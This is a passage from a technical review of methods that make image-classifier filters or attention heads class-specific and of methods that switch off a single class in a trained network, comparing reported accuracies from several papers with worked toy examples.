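Liang and colleagues trained three networks with and without gates. The last column gives the average sum of a filter's gates, calculated from their figures.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy with gates | Accuracy without gates | Sum of gates per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 91.92% | 91.69% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 67.84% | 69.76% | 1.6 |
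| ResNet-152 | Six animals from PASCAL VOC | 85.18% | 84.47% | 1.2 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is 23 of 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. The two networks compared on PASCAL had different layers frozen and different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. On ImageNet the gates lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, or about 960 of the 50,000 validation images. The conclusion that gates do not reduce accuracy therefore holds for CIFAR-10 and PASCAL but not for ImageNet.

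A shortage of filters may explain the loss. ResNet-20 has 64 filters in its last layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or about six per class. ResNet-18 has 512 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With gates that sum to 1.6 per filter, that layer has the equivalent of about 820 fully open gates, fewer than one per class. Training the same network with a wider last layer would test this.

Liang and colleagues measured how specific the filters became by computing each filter's mutual information with every class, then averaging the filters' highest values. On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.160 with gates and 0.112 without. A perfect detector of one of the ten classes would score about 0.33 in nats, the unit their software uses. The average filter therefore scored about half the maximum with gates and a third without, so the gates made filters clearly more specific, but still far from responding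 to only one class.

The ImageNet scores, 0.626 with gates and 0.551 without, are harder to interpret because even a perfect detector of one class in 1,000 would score only 0.008 nats. The calculation must have used a different scale or a sample in which each class was much more common. The gated network still does better on this measure, but these values aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

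### Removal, overlap and practical uses

In the removal test described earlier, only the gated network lost the ability to recognise planes. From that network, Liang and colleagues removed every filter whose gate for "plane" exceeded 0.5. From the standard network, they removed the 10% of filters most active on planes. The two removals were probably about the same size, since 10% of 64 filters is about six. Removing the filters for two classes together gave a similar result. But they didn't compare these results with removing random sets of filters, and the test covered only one small network.

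On correctly classified images, the average activations of the 64 filters for a class closely matched that class's row of gates, but on misclassified images they also resembled the rows of related classes, such as "truck" for cars and "plane" for ships. Liang and colleagues suggest that shared filters cause these errors by picking up features common to both classes, though the same pattern would appear if the misclassified images looked like the other class.

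For the next experiments, they fixed the gates before training. In ResNet-20, each class received six filters of its own, and the remaining four served all classes. In AlexNet, each class had 25 filters of its own and six were shared. They chose the split for ResNet-20 by examining the learned gates of 20 such networks. (The ResNet-20 in the table above must have had almost no shared filters, since its gates sum to 1.0 per filter and each filter needs one gate of 1.)

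Liang and colleagues then compared the filters' weights, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means that two filters respond to nearly the same pattern, while a cosine near 0 means that their weights are almost orthogonal. In the gated networks, filters for the same class were correlated and filters for different classes were nearly orthogonal. The standard networks had no such groups. When the researchers picked the filters most active on each class, the average correlation between filters for different classes was about half as large with gates as without.

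This follows from the training, because the gates block a frog filter on pictures of planes. Responding to plane features therefore has no benefit in training, and the filter's weights move away from those features. Less overlap between groups would also help explain why frog filters couldn't replace the missing plane filters. But filters with orthogonal weights can still respond to the same pictures, as when a sky filter and a wing filter are both active on most pictures of planes.

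Liang and colleagues also tested whether single filters located objects better with gates. They marked the region where a filter was most active and divided its overlap with the object's true outline by the total area the two covered. For cats in the PASCAL animal data, this measure averaged 0.47 with gates and 0.38 without. For the combined map of all filters, it was 0.40 with gates and 0.37 without. Most of the other animals showed gains too. These results come from the ResNet-152 pair, whose training settings differed, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement.

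Another possible use is detecting adversarial images. In early layers, such an image still resembles its original class, while in late layers it resembles the false one. Clearer class patterns should make this mismatch easier to notice. Liang and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to detect attacked images from the pooled activations of every convolutional layer in ResNet-20. With three types of attack and three sizes of training set, the error rate was lower for the gated network in all nine comparisons. The largest training set gave these results:

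| Attack | Error with gates | Error without gates |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.84% | 4.15% |
| PGD | 3.25% | 4.08% |
| CW | 5.87% | 6.46% |

The differences are small, and the averages over five runs are still noisy. For PGD without gates, the error rose from 5.03% to 6.20% when the training set doubled, then fell to 4.08% when it doubled again. The gated network also resisted two attacks that use only its output probabilities. Changing a single pixel fooled it in 2% of attempts, compared with 14% for the standard network. Liang and colleagues only guess at the reason, and neither experiment tests whether an attacker who knows about the gates could bypass them.

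### Rewarding and penalising selectivity directly

The gates encourage specific filters indirectly. Leavitt and Morcos instead put the class selectivity index itself into the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y) - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's mean selectivity, averaged over the filters in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting, so their accuracy figures are more reliable than those from a single pair of networks.

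As earlier sections described, ResNet-20 lost little accuracy when the penalty made its filters less selective. ResNet18 improved on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. With $\alpha = -1$, its mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Penalties stronger than about −3.5 were increasingly harmful. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity fivefold lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

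Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest $\alpha$ tested, 0.1. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that ordinary training already makes filters about as selective as they can be without harming the network.

They checked several other explanations. One was that the network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single filters into combinations of filters, where the index wouldn't detect it. They therefore searched for the most selective combinations. Stronger penalties lowered this maximum selectivity too, so the selectivity hadn't merely moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Class information apparently remained easy to recover close to the output, even when single filters were less selective.

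The reward has a different loophole, because a filter that is nearly always off can score very high. Under strong rewards, many filters in ResNet-20 stopped responding altogether. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the training with leaky ReLUs, which let through a fraction of negative values and so keep filters from getting stuck at zero. No filters stopped responding, but accuracy still collapsed. At $\alpha = 0.7$, accuracy had already fallen by 5% even though most filters in ResNet-20 still responded to over 80% of images.

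### Why the two results differ

On CIFAR-10, gates made ResNet-20's filters more class-specific without visibly harming the network, but rewarding selectivity harmed the same type of network. One difference is that the gates act on the last convolutional layer, while the reward acts on all convolutional layers, including early ones that detect edges and colours, which should be useful for many classes.

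Leavitt and Morcos also applied their term to only the first or last three layers. Penalising selectivity in the first three layers helped ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet-20. In the last three layers, the penalty lowered ResNet-20's accuracy and raised ResNet18's by less than half a point at best. Selectivity therefore seems more useful late in a network, which supports putting the gates in the last layer. But rewarding selectivity in the last three layers lowered accuracy immediately in both networks, so the layer can't be the whole explanation.

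The form of the constraint probably matters more. The selectivity reward favours a filter that responds to a single class, even if the filter is needed to recognise others. A wheel filter that averages 0.9 on cars, 0.8 on trucks and 0.1 on the other eight classes of CIFAR-10 has a selectivity of 0.67. If its average on trucks falls to 0.1, its selectivity rises to 0.80, although the network may have lost a good way to recognise trucks. The reward also doesn't ensure that every class gets enough filters.

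The gates do not fully prevent classes from sharing filters. They allow sharing if the bound $g$ is loose enough, although it was at its minimum for CIFAR-10. Even at that minimum, a closed gate blocks a filter only on the gated path, which ResNet-20 used in one epoch out of three. On the standard path, the wheel filter can still respond to trucks and contribute to their score. The mutual information scores suggest that many filters still respond to some extent to classes other than their own.

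The number of classes is a weaker explanation. The gates may have lowered accuracy on ImageNet because there were too few filters per class, but ResNet-20 has about six filters per class on CIFAR-10 and still lost accuracy when trained with the selectivity reward.

It's also unclear how much more selective the gates made the filters by the measure that Leavitt and Morcos used. Liang and colleagues reported mutual information, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. A fairer comparison would compute the selectivity index of a gated network, then reward selectivity in the last layer of a standard network until it reached the same level. For now, the evidence suggests that the last layer can be moderately specialised with little loss of accuracy when there are few classes, but not that specialisation improves accuracy.

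### Filters for object parts

A filter that responds only to cats could still respond to a mixture of heads, legs and fur. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to make each filter respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. They used only class labels, with no labels for the parts.

Their method starts from the place where a filter's activation map is strongest and treats it as the location of the part. For every possible location $\mu$ on an $n$ by $n$ map, they define a template that is highest at $\mu$ and falls off around it:

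$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\, -1\right)$$

The distance $\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1$ counts steps along rows and columns, and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 4$, the template falls to zero at a quarter of the map's width from the peak and to its lowest value at half the width. The network multiplies the map by the template and sets negative results to zero, which removes activations far from the peak. This mask depends only on the filter's own activations, so, unlike the class gates, it also works on new images.

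An additional loss trains the filter to fit the templates. The method assigns each filter the class whose images activate it most. On images of that class, the map should match the template around its strongest point. On all other images, it should match a negative template with the same low value everywhere, which means that the filter should stay off. Formally, the loss is the negative mutual information between the filter's maps $X$ and the set of templates $T$:

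$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\mathrm{MI}(X; T)$$

Zhang and colleagues show that minimising this loss reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's class and about where on the feature map the filter is active. A filter that responded to both of a cat's eyes would do badly on location, because it would be active in two places. They accept this and suggest that the left and right eye could have separate filters.

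They applied the method to AlexNet and three VGG networks, using 37 animal categories from three datasets that mark body parts. On two measures, the new filters picked out object parts much more consistently than ordinary filters did. They warn that the constraint may make the networks slightly worse at telling classes apart. They left out residual networks because a skip connection usually mixes the patterns of different filters in one map. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pursue the same goal of one object part per filter without part labels.

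Tying a filter to both a part and a class makes it easier to describe, but prevents classes from sharing it. One ear filter could serve both cats and dogs, but the method would push the network to learn a separate one for each. With many similar classes, this could require far more filters. Tying filters to single classes also contrasts with Bau and colleagues' finding that, in an ordinary network, the filters that best match human concepts are those that matter to many classes.

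### Class-specific queries

A transformer can give each class its own attention pattern without giving each class its own head. *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes a network called INTR that does this. INTR learns a separate query for each class, so each class gets its own summary of the image, whereas an ordinary classifier summarises the image once and compares that summary with a different list of weights for each class.

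An encoder first turns the image into a grid of vectors. A second stage, the decoder, compares the query for class $c$ with the keys of all positions and takes a weighted average of their values. INTR then scores every class with the same learned vector $w$, which indicates whether the class is present. Ignoring multiple heads and some other steps, the logit is

$$s_c = \sum_j \alpha_c[j]\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

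where $\alpha_c[j]$ is the attention that class $c$ pays to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value there. The number $w \cdot v_j$ is the same for all classes, so classes can differ only in where they attend.

Suppose an image has three patches for which $w \cdot v_j$ is 5, 1 and 0. A "cardinal" query with attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets a logit of 4.1. A "blue jay" query with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 gets 1.4. To classify the image correctly as a cardinal, the cardinal query has to attend to the high-scoring patch more than the other queries do.

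An ordinary classifier doesn't have this constraint. Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025) point out in *PROMPT-CAM* that a transformer could in theory give every patch the same value vector that already identifies the class. The final weights would then produce the right answer wherever the class token attended, so the attention map would explain nothing. With a shared vector $w$, identical values would instead give every class the same score.

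Paul and colleagues tested INTR on eight datasets of closely related classes, such as species of birds and butterflies or models of cars. In their example for the painted bunting, a songbird, each of the eight attention heads focused on a different feature, and most did so consistently across pictures. In a misclassified picture of the same species, the attention was inconsistent.

They call these attention maps faithful because changing the weights changes the score. That holds for the last step, but a position's value may contain information from elsewhere in the image. In the vision transformers that Vilas and colleagues studied, even the representations of background patches often encoded the correct class. Attention to a bird's wing therefore doesn't prove that the evidence came only from the wing. The queries also exchange information with each other before they attend to the image,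 so a class's score depends partly on which other classes are included.

### Class-specific prompts

INTR needs an encoder and a decoder, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that it usually requires training the whole network on the new classes. Their method, Prompt-CAM, adds one learned token per class to an existing vision transformer, and they call these tokens prompts. The transformer's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only the prompts and a shared scoring vector $w$, using the usual cross-entropy. If $z_c$ is the final state of the prompt for class $c$, its logit is

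$$s_c = w \cdot z_c$$

In the simpler version, the class prompts enter at the first layer and pass through the whole network, so they have to adapt the frozen network to the new dataset as well as find features of particular classes. They also attend to early patch features, which contain little information about fine differences between classes. The preferred version adds class prompts only at the last layer. Earlier layers receive other learned prompts that adapt the network but don't belong to any class.

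The supplement to *PROMPT-CAM* varies how many layers the class prompts pass through. As the number increases, accuracy falls steadily and the prompts' attention spreads out. In pictures of a red-winged blackbird, prompts restricted to the last layer focus on the red patch on the wing. Prompts that pass through six to eight layers attend to broader regions of the bird. With ten or eleven layers, the attention is scattered and the network gets the species wrong.

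The preferred version also loses some accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because a model suited to detailed analysis must have limited capacity. Without such limits, they expect a network to find shortcuts in the data that help with classification but not with analysis. In the supplement, they report a slight decline and attribute it to the prompts' focus on the object instead of its surroundings. In a dark, distant picture of a painted bunting, Prompt-CAM failed to find the species' typical features and misclassified the bird. A standard classifier on top of the frozen network classified it correctly, apparently from more general features of the image.

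This explanation is plausible, but a few selected pictures can't establish it. One could test it by replacing the backgrounds in the bird pictures and checking whether the standard classifier loses its advantage. Some methods, such as the gates on CIFAR-10, also make parts more class-specific without losing accuracy.

To find out which heads matter for a prediction, Chowdhury and colleagues replace one head's attention at a time, for the correct class, with equal weights on all patches. They start with the head whose replacement lowers the class's score least and stop when any further replacement would change the prediction. The remaining heads show which features were enough for the classification.

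Prompt-CAM gives each class its own prompt, but all classes share the same attention heads. On a dataset of 200 bird species, about four of the 12 heads captured the critical features for most species. The two most important heads were 9 and 10 for the cardinal, 6 and 10 for the yellow-breasted chat, and 6 and 9 for the red-faced cormorant. For the cardinal, head 9 attended to the black pattern on the face and head 10 to the red belly, but the same heads can pick out different features when another species' prompt supplies the query.

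The prompts aren't entirely independent either, because they can attend to each other in the last layer. Leaving some out changes the scores of the rest. Chowdhury and colleagues use this by running the network with only the prompts for the correct species and a similar one, to bring out the features that distinguish the two.

### Assigning labels to heads in advance

Koresh and colleagues propose assigning a set of labels to each attention head before training and strengthening the head's learning on images with those labels. The sets could overlap, be random, or group similar classes, as the CIFAR-100 superclasses do. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, the heads did specialise in their assigned labels, and they think the method might raise accuracy.

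They expect a gain mainly because, after ordinary training, labels that belong to one head have higher accuracy, but as discussed earlier, those labels may simply be easier to recognise. Gross and colleagues' experiments with more heads also give little reason to expect a gain. In the closest experiment with published figures, Tzach and colleagues' convolutional network adapted well to arbitrary labels assigned in advance but gained no accuracy from them.

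Even if assigned heads specialise as intended, the network may still classify their labels correctly without them, since the skip connections and other heads can carry the same information. One could test this by training several networks with labels assigned to heads, removing one head at a time, and comparing the drop in accuracy on that head's labels with the drop on all other labels. Repeating the removals in ordinarily trained networks would show whether the assignment had made the classes more dependent on their heads.

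## Switching a class off in a trained network

Class unlearning means making a trained classifier stop recognising one class while keeping the rest, for example when the people who supplied that class's images withdraw their consent. The most thorough method is to retrain the network from scratch without the class, but that can take hours. Blocking the parts of the network that recognise the class often takes only seconds, and the removals of "ski resort" and of dogs described earlier suggest that it can work.

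Switching off a class takes three steps and sometimes a fourth. The first is to score the network's filters or attention projections for the target class. The second is to decide how many of the highest-scoring ones to block, and the third is to choose how to block them, for example by setting them to zero or partially reducing them. If the other classes lose too much accuracy, the fourth step is a short round of training on their images, which can repair the network.

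### A toy example with four filters

An example network has three classes, "plane", "bird" and "ship", and four filters in its last layer. The table gives each filter's mean pooled activation on pictures of each class and its weight to each logit.

| Filter | Activation: planes | Activation: birds | Activation: ships | Weight to "plane" | Weight to "bird" | Weight to "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
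| Wing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sky | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Feather | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For an average picture of a plane, the plane logit is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The wing filter supplies 6 of the 8, so it is the obvious filter to block. Setting it to zero changes the logits as follows:

| Pictures of | Before: plane, bird, ship | After: plane, bird, ship |
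|---|---|---|
| Planes | 8, 5, 4 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Birds | 3, 5, 2 | −1, 3, 2 |
| Ships | 1, 1, 6 | 1, 1, 6 |

The network now classifies the average plane as a ship. Ships are unaffected because they never activated the wing filter. The average bird is still classified as a bird, but its lead over the runner-up has shrunk from 2 to 1, and some birds have lost their lead. For a bird with more sky behind it, where the sky filter is at 3 instead of 1, the bird logit used to beat the ship logit by 7 to 6, but without the wing filter it loses by 5 to 6. This collateral loss falls on birds because they share the wing filter with planes, the target class.

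A much simpler way to switch off the plane class is to delete its logit. The network then classifies planes as birds rather than ships, by 5 to 4, and no correct bird or ship classifications are lost because the logits for those classes stay the same. Any method that blocks filters should be compared with this one.

### Scoring the parts

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, were among the first to choose filters for this purpose. They worked on federated learning, in which the training images stay on users' own devices, so they needed a score that uses only average activations. They borrowed one from text search, called TF-IDF, which ranks a word highly for a document if the word is frequent there and rare in other documents. With filters as words and classes as documents, the score of filter $j$ is

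$$\frac{A_j}{\sum_k A_k}\cdot\log\frac{1+N}{1+n_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the filter's mean activation on the target class, the sum runs over all filters in the layer, and $N$ is the number of classes. The number $n_j$ counts the classes on which the filter is at least as active as the layer's average filter. In the toy network, the wing filter passes this test for planes and birds and scores 0.6 × log(4/3), or 0.17. The sky filter passes it for all three classes and scores 0, although it is also quite active on planes.

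*Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (Gong, Yang and Tang, 2025) uses a simpler comparison. It takes the highest value in a filter's activation map for each image, averages these peaks over the target class, and subtracts their average over all other classes. A small object can produce a high peak even if it barely raises the average over the whole map. If the toy activations were peaks, the wing filter would score 3 − 1 = 2 and the sky filter 2 − 1 = 1, so the sky filter would be the next to be blocked. Blocking it would hurt the ship class, which depends on it more than the plane class does.

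Neither score uses the filter's weights to the class. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, include them by tracing the target's output backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units $k$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{a_k w_{kj}}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'j}}\,R_j$$

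Here $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight to unit $j$. For the average plane, the plane logit of 8 splits into 6 for the wing filter and 2 for the sky filter. Chang and colleagues list the most relevant neurons for each of a few dozen images, then rank neurons by how many lists they appear in. This keeps one unusual image from deciding the ranking.

The most recent method, *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), needs the least information. For a ResNet-18, it scores each of the 512 channels in the last block by its mean activation on the target images, without gradients, labels or images of other classes. A channel that responds to everything would therefore score high. In practice the most active channels were fairly specific, but less so when the network had more classes. Muizz and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing each channel's mean activation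 on the target with its mean on the other classes, using the same kind of index as Morcos and colleagues. For the most active quarter of the channels, selectivity averaged 0.57 on CIFAR-10, 0.41 on CIFAR-20 (CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses as labels) and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. As more classes share the same 512 channels, it becomes harder to find channels that one can block safely.

Scoring neurons by activation alone did not work for the feed-forward layers of a vision transformer. Muizz and colleagues had to score each neuron by its average direct contribution to the target class's logit over the target images, calculated much as described earlier for attention heads. A very active neuron may write in a direction that is unrelated to the class or even lowers the class's logit. Activation is a better guide in a ResNet, because the classifier reads the last channels directly and their activations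 are never negative.

### How many parts to block

Blocking too few parts of a network can leave its accuracy on the target class almost unchanged. Chang and colleagues blocked neurons in one fully connected layer of a VGG-16 for mini-ImageNet. Accuracy on the target class fell from 88% to 56% with 4% of the neurons blocked, to 18% with 8%, and to zero with 10%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 83%. On MNIST, blocking 4% of the neurons changed nothing, and bringing accuracy on the target class below 1% required blocking about 16%. Chang and colleagues attribute these thresholds to redundancy between neurons.

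UnAct shows the same redundancy in a convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, it weakens the highest-scoring 1% of channels, six of the 512, to a hundredth of their strength, then rescores the channels and repeats. Muizz and colleagues measure the distance between the edited network and one retrained without the class by adding the accuracy gap on the target class to the gap on the other classes. This distance was 93.7 points for the untouched network, 90.0 after one round, 52.7 after ten and 0.08 after 20. Weakened channels score lower, so later rounds mostly pick new ones, and 20 rounds can affect up to 120 channels. Weakening the top quarter in a single round worked nearly as well, with a distance of 0.15 points.

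Switching off a class seems to require blocking fewer parts of the network when fewer parts are specific to that class. In a ResNet-50, Chang and colleagues had to block about 25% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 10% for CIFAR-100. For "ski resort", one of 365 classes, Bau and colleagues needed to block only 20 of 512 filters. Dividing 512 channels evenly among ten classes would give each class about 50. With more classes, each class therefore has a smaller block of channels, but those channels also serve more of the other classes.

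### Zero, scaling or a limited range

Chang and colleagues set all the incoming weights of the chosen neurons to zero, so each neuron gives the same output for every image. Adding random noise to the neurons instead worked much worse. With noise, the network still recognised the target class in CIFAR-10 at least 95% of the time, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 98% to 79% or lower.

Gong and colleagues scale filters down according to their rank. If a layer has $N_p$ filters to block, the weights of the filter at rank $k$ are multiplied by $1 - S_k$, with

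$$S_k = \max\left(\lambda,\ 1-\frac{k}{N_p}\right)$$

In a layer of 64 filters, blocking 5% means blocking four filters. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the method multiplies their weights by 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, it multiplies them all by zero, so varying $\lambda$ compares soft and hard blocks on the same filters. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both settings reduced accuracy on the target class to zero, but accuracy on the other nine classes was 90.3% with $\lambda = 0.4$ and 66.5% with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher, at 91.7%, but the network still classified 5.3% of the target images correctly.

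Scaling a filter down instead of zeroing it helps because the target class's logit only has to fall below another class's. The toy network classifies planes as ships once the gate on the wing filter drops below one-third. But it misclassifies the bird against a large sky at any gate below one-half, so every gate low enough to switch off planes also gets this bird wrong.

A block that depends on the activation could. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activation on the target class, and set the neuron to zero only when its activation lies between

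$$\mu - 2.5\,\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + 2.5\,\sigma$$

If the wing filter's activations on planes have a standard deviation of 0.3, this range runs from 2.25 to 3.75. The filter is then off for most planes, but a bird with an activation of 2 keeps its full signal.

Haider and colleagues tested the idea on language models that classify text, not on image classifiers. One task was to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. Fully blocking half the neurons near the end of GPT-2 lowered accuracy by 81.0 percentage points on the target category and 15.4 on the others. Blocking them only within the target's range lowered it by 78.2 and 1.5 points. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, range blocking lowered accuracy by 98.6 points on the target but also by 66.3 on the other categories, where full blocking lowered it by 91.2. In BERT, neither method lowered accuracy on the target by more than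 3 points, so range blocking doesn't reliably switch off only the target category.

The method may work less well for image filters. Haider and colleagues found that activations in their models followed roughly bell-shaped distributions, with limited overlap between categories in the most important neurons. A filter's output after a ReLU is often exactly zero and can vary widely within a class. If the standard deviation for planes were 1 instead of 0.3, the range would run from 0.5 to 5.5 and include the birds, making the block no better than a hard zero.

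### Repairing the other classes

Wang and colleagues remove the chosen channels entirely, which on its own badly damages the network. In a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, removing 5% of the channels lowered accuracy on the target class from 91.5% to zero, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 83.3% to 20.8%. In a ResNet56 and a VGG19, accuracy on the other nine fell to 11.11%, which is what a network scores on nine equally common classes if it always predicts the same one of them. Zero accuracy on the target class is weak evidence of selectivity when the network can hardly recognise any class.

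Further training without the target's images then raised the ResNet20's accuracy on the other nine classes to 86.4%, slightly above the 86.3% of a network retrained from scratch. Both figures exceed the original 83.3%, at least partly because nine classes are easier to tell apart than ten. The whole procedure was 8.9 times as fast as retraining.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from choosing the right channels. A network that trains long enough without pictures of a class tends to stop predicting it anyway. Wang and colleagues did not compare their choice with random channels, and a later study gives reason to doubt that the choice matters much if the network is trained afterwards.

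In that study, Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, combine unlearning with ordinary pruning, so that one procedure both removes a class and makes the network smaller. They score each group of connected weights by how strongly it affects the unlearning compared with the other classes:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{uni}}(\text{target images})\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla L(\text{other images})\rVert^2+\epsilon}}$$

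The numerator uses the gradient of a loss that pushes predictions on the target images towards equal probabilities for all classes. The denominator uses the gradient of the ordinary loss on the remaining images, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. A first round of training shrinks the weights with high scores while making the network worse at the target class. Next, the method removes half the channels in each layer, with priority given to those that have high scores and are otherwise unimportant. A final round of training restores accuracy on the other classes and continues the unlearning.

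On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this method removed a class completely and left 93.9% accuracy on the others, averaged over all ten choices of class. Retraining without the class and then pruning gave 94.3%. But the same pruning procedure with no unlearning terms also removed the class completely, and it left 94.7%. Tai and colleagues measure the average gap to the retrained and pruned network, which was 0.14 points for their method and 0.15 for plain pruning. The unlearning terms made almost no difference for whole classes. They helped more for forgetting a random half of the training images, where they reduced the gap from 0.78 to 0.06 points.

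*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing weights chosen for their importance to a class with weights chosen at random. Over three runs on the class "apple", its recovery measure averaged 50.5% for the weights chosen for importance and 52.8% for the random ones, but individual runs differed by much more than 2.3 points.

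### Results side by side

The table shows accuracy after switching the class off. The second-to-last column gives the accuracy on the remaining classes of a network retrained without the class, and the last column gives the time the switch took.

| Source | Network and dataset | Target class | Other classes | Retrained network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 1/9 of retraining |
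| Wang and colleagues | ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 57.2% | 57.1% | 1/10 of retraining |
| Gong and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 90.3% | 92.3% | 0.13 s |
| Gong and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 74.5% | 78.2% | 0.09 s |
| Gong and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 0.13 s |
| Chang and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 97% | 96% | 14.4 s |
| Chang and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 82% | 82% | 0.5 s |
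| Chang and colleagues | VGG-16, mini-ImageNet | 0% | 83% | 83% | 1.4 s |
| Muizz and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 18.3 s |
| Muizz and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 0.12 s |
| Muizz and colleagues | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 91.9% | 98.5% | 73 s |
| Tai and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 984 s |

The times come from different computers, and only Wang and colleagues and Tai and colleagues include further training. Some of the accuracies are probably too favourable, because Chang and colleagues chose neurons using test images and Muizz and colleagues chose their settings by test accuracy.

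Gong and colleagues' method also requires training the network with an extra penalty, $\lVert WW^{\top} - I\rVert$, where each row of $W$ holds one filter's weights. The penalty is smallest when all the filters in a layer are at right angles to each other. When they blocked 5% of the filters in an ordinary ResNet-18, it still recognised 43.3% of the target images, compared with none for the network trained with the penalty. The method therefore doesn't work on an ordinary network that has already been trained, unless blocking more filters would be enough.

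Even with this preparation, accuracy on the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 fell by nearly 4 points, while UnAct caused no drop on an ordinary ResNet-18. This is probably because Gong and colleagues block filters in every layer, including early ones that serve many classes, while UnAct changes only the last block. A few more epochs of training, which took about 16 seconds, brought their network's accuracy back up to 92.5%.

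UnAct's main advantage is that it needs very few images. With five images of the target class, its distance to the retrained network was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. Selective synaptic dampening, an established method that uses gradients to find and weaken the weights important to a class, was 90 points away on CIFAR-10 with the same five images, but within 0.3 points with all 5,000. UnAct always weakens a fixed share of the channels, whereas selective synaptic dampening weakens every weight whose estimated importance passes a threshold, so poor estimates can make it damage the whole network.

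Switching off several classes in turn is harder, because each request weakens channels that the remaining classes also use. After five separate requests on CIFAR-10, UnAct still left 96.6% accuracy on the remaining classes. Between the first and fifth requests, however, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 85.1% to 70.1% on CIFAR-20 and from 76.4% to 70.8% on CIFAR-100.

Muizz and colleagues also tested the simple switch from the toy example, which disables the target's logit and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Its distance to the retrained network was 0.09 points on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.08, 0.80 and 1.15 for UnAct. It also gave more natural answers for the target images, assigning 62% of them on CIFAR-10 to the class that the retrained network chose, compared with 31% for UnAct. If the only aim is to stop a network from outputting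 a class, disabling the logit is hard to improve on. Blocking filters would be worth the extra work if it removed more of what the network has learned, but after every method they tested, a new linear classifier could still identify the target class from the network's features.

### Switching the class back on

Removing a gate or a range block restores the original network exactly, because both act on activations while the network runs and leave the weights unchanged. The owner only has to store a list of parts with their gate values or ranges.

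UnAct and soft pruning change weights only by multiplying them, so if no factor is zero, dividing by the same factors recovers the original weights, apart from rounding errors. For UnAct on CIFAR-10, this requires a record of which six channels it weakened in each of the 20 rounds. Setting weights to zero erases their old values, so the owner has to save a copy first. Chang and colleagues change only one layer, so the copy is small.

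If a network is trained further after pruning, a record of the removed filters and their old weights is not enough to undo the change. The training alters the remaining weights, and the old filters may not work with them. Restoring the class exactly as it was after using Wang and colleagues' method or PruneForget therefore requires a full copy of the original network. Without that copy, the class may still be easy to teach again. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods leave enough structure behind for a small update to restore the class.

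## Training a network whose classes can be switched
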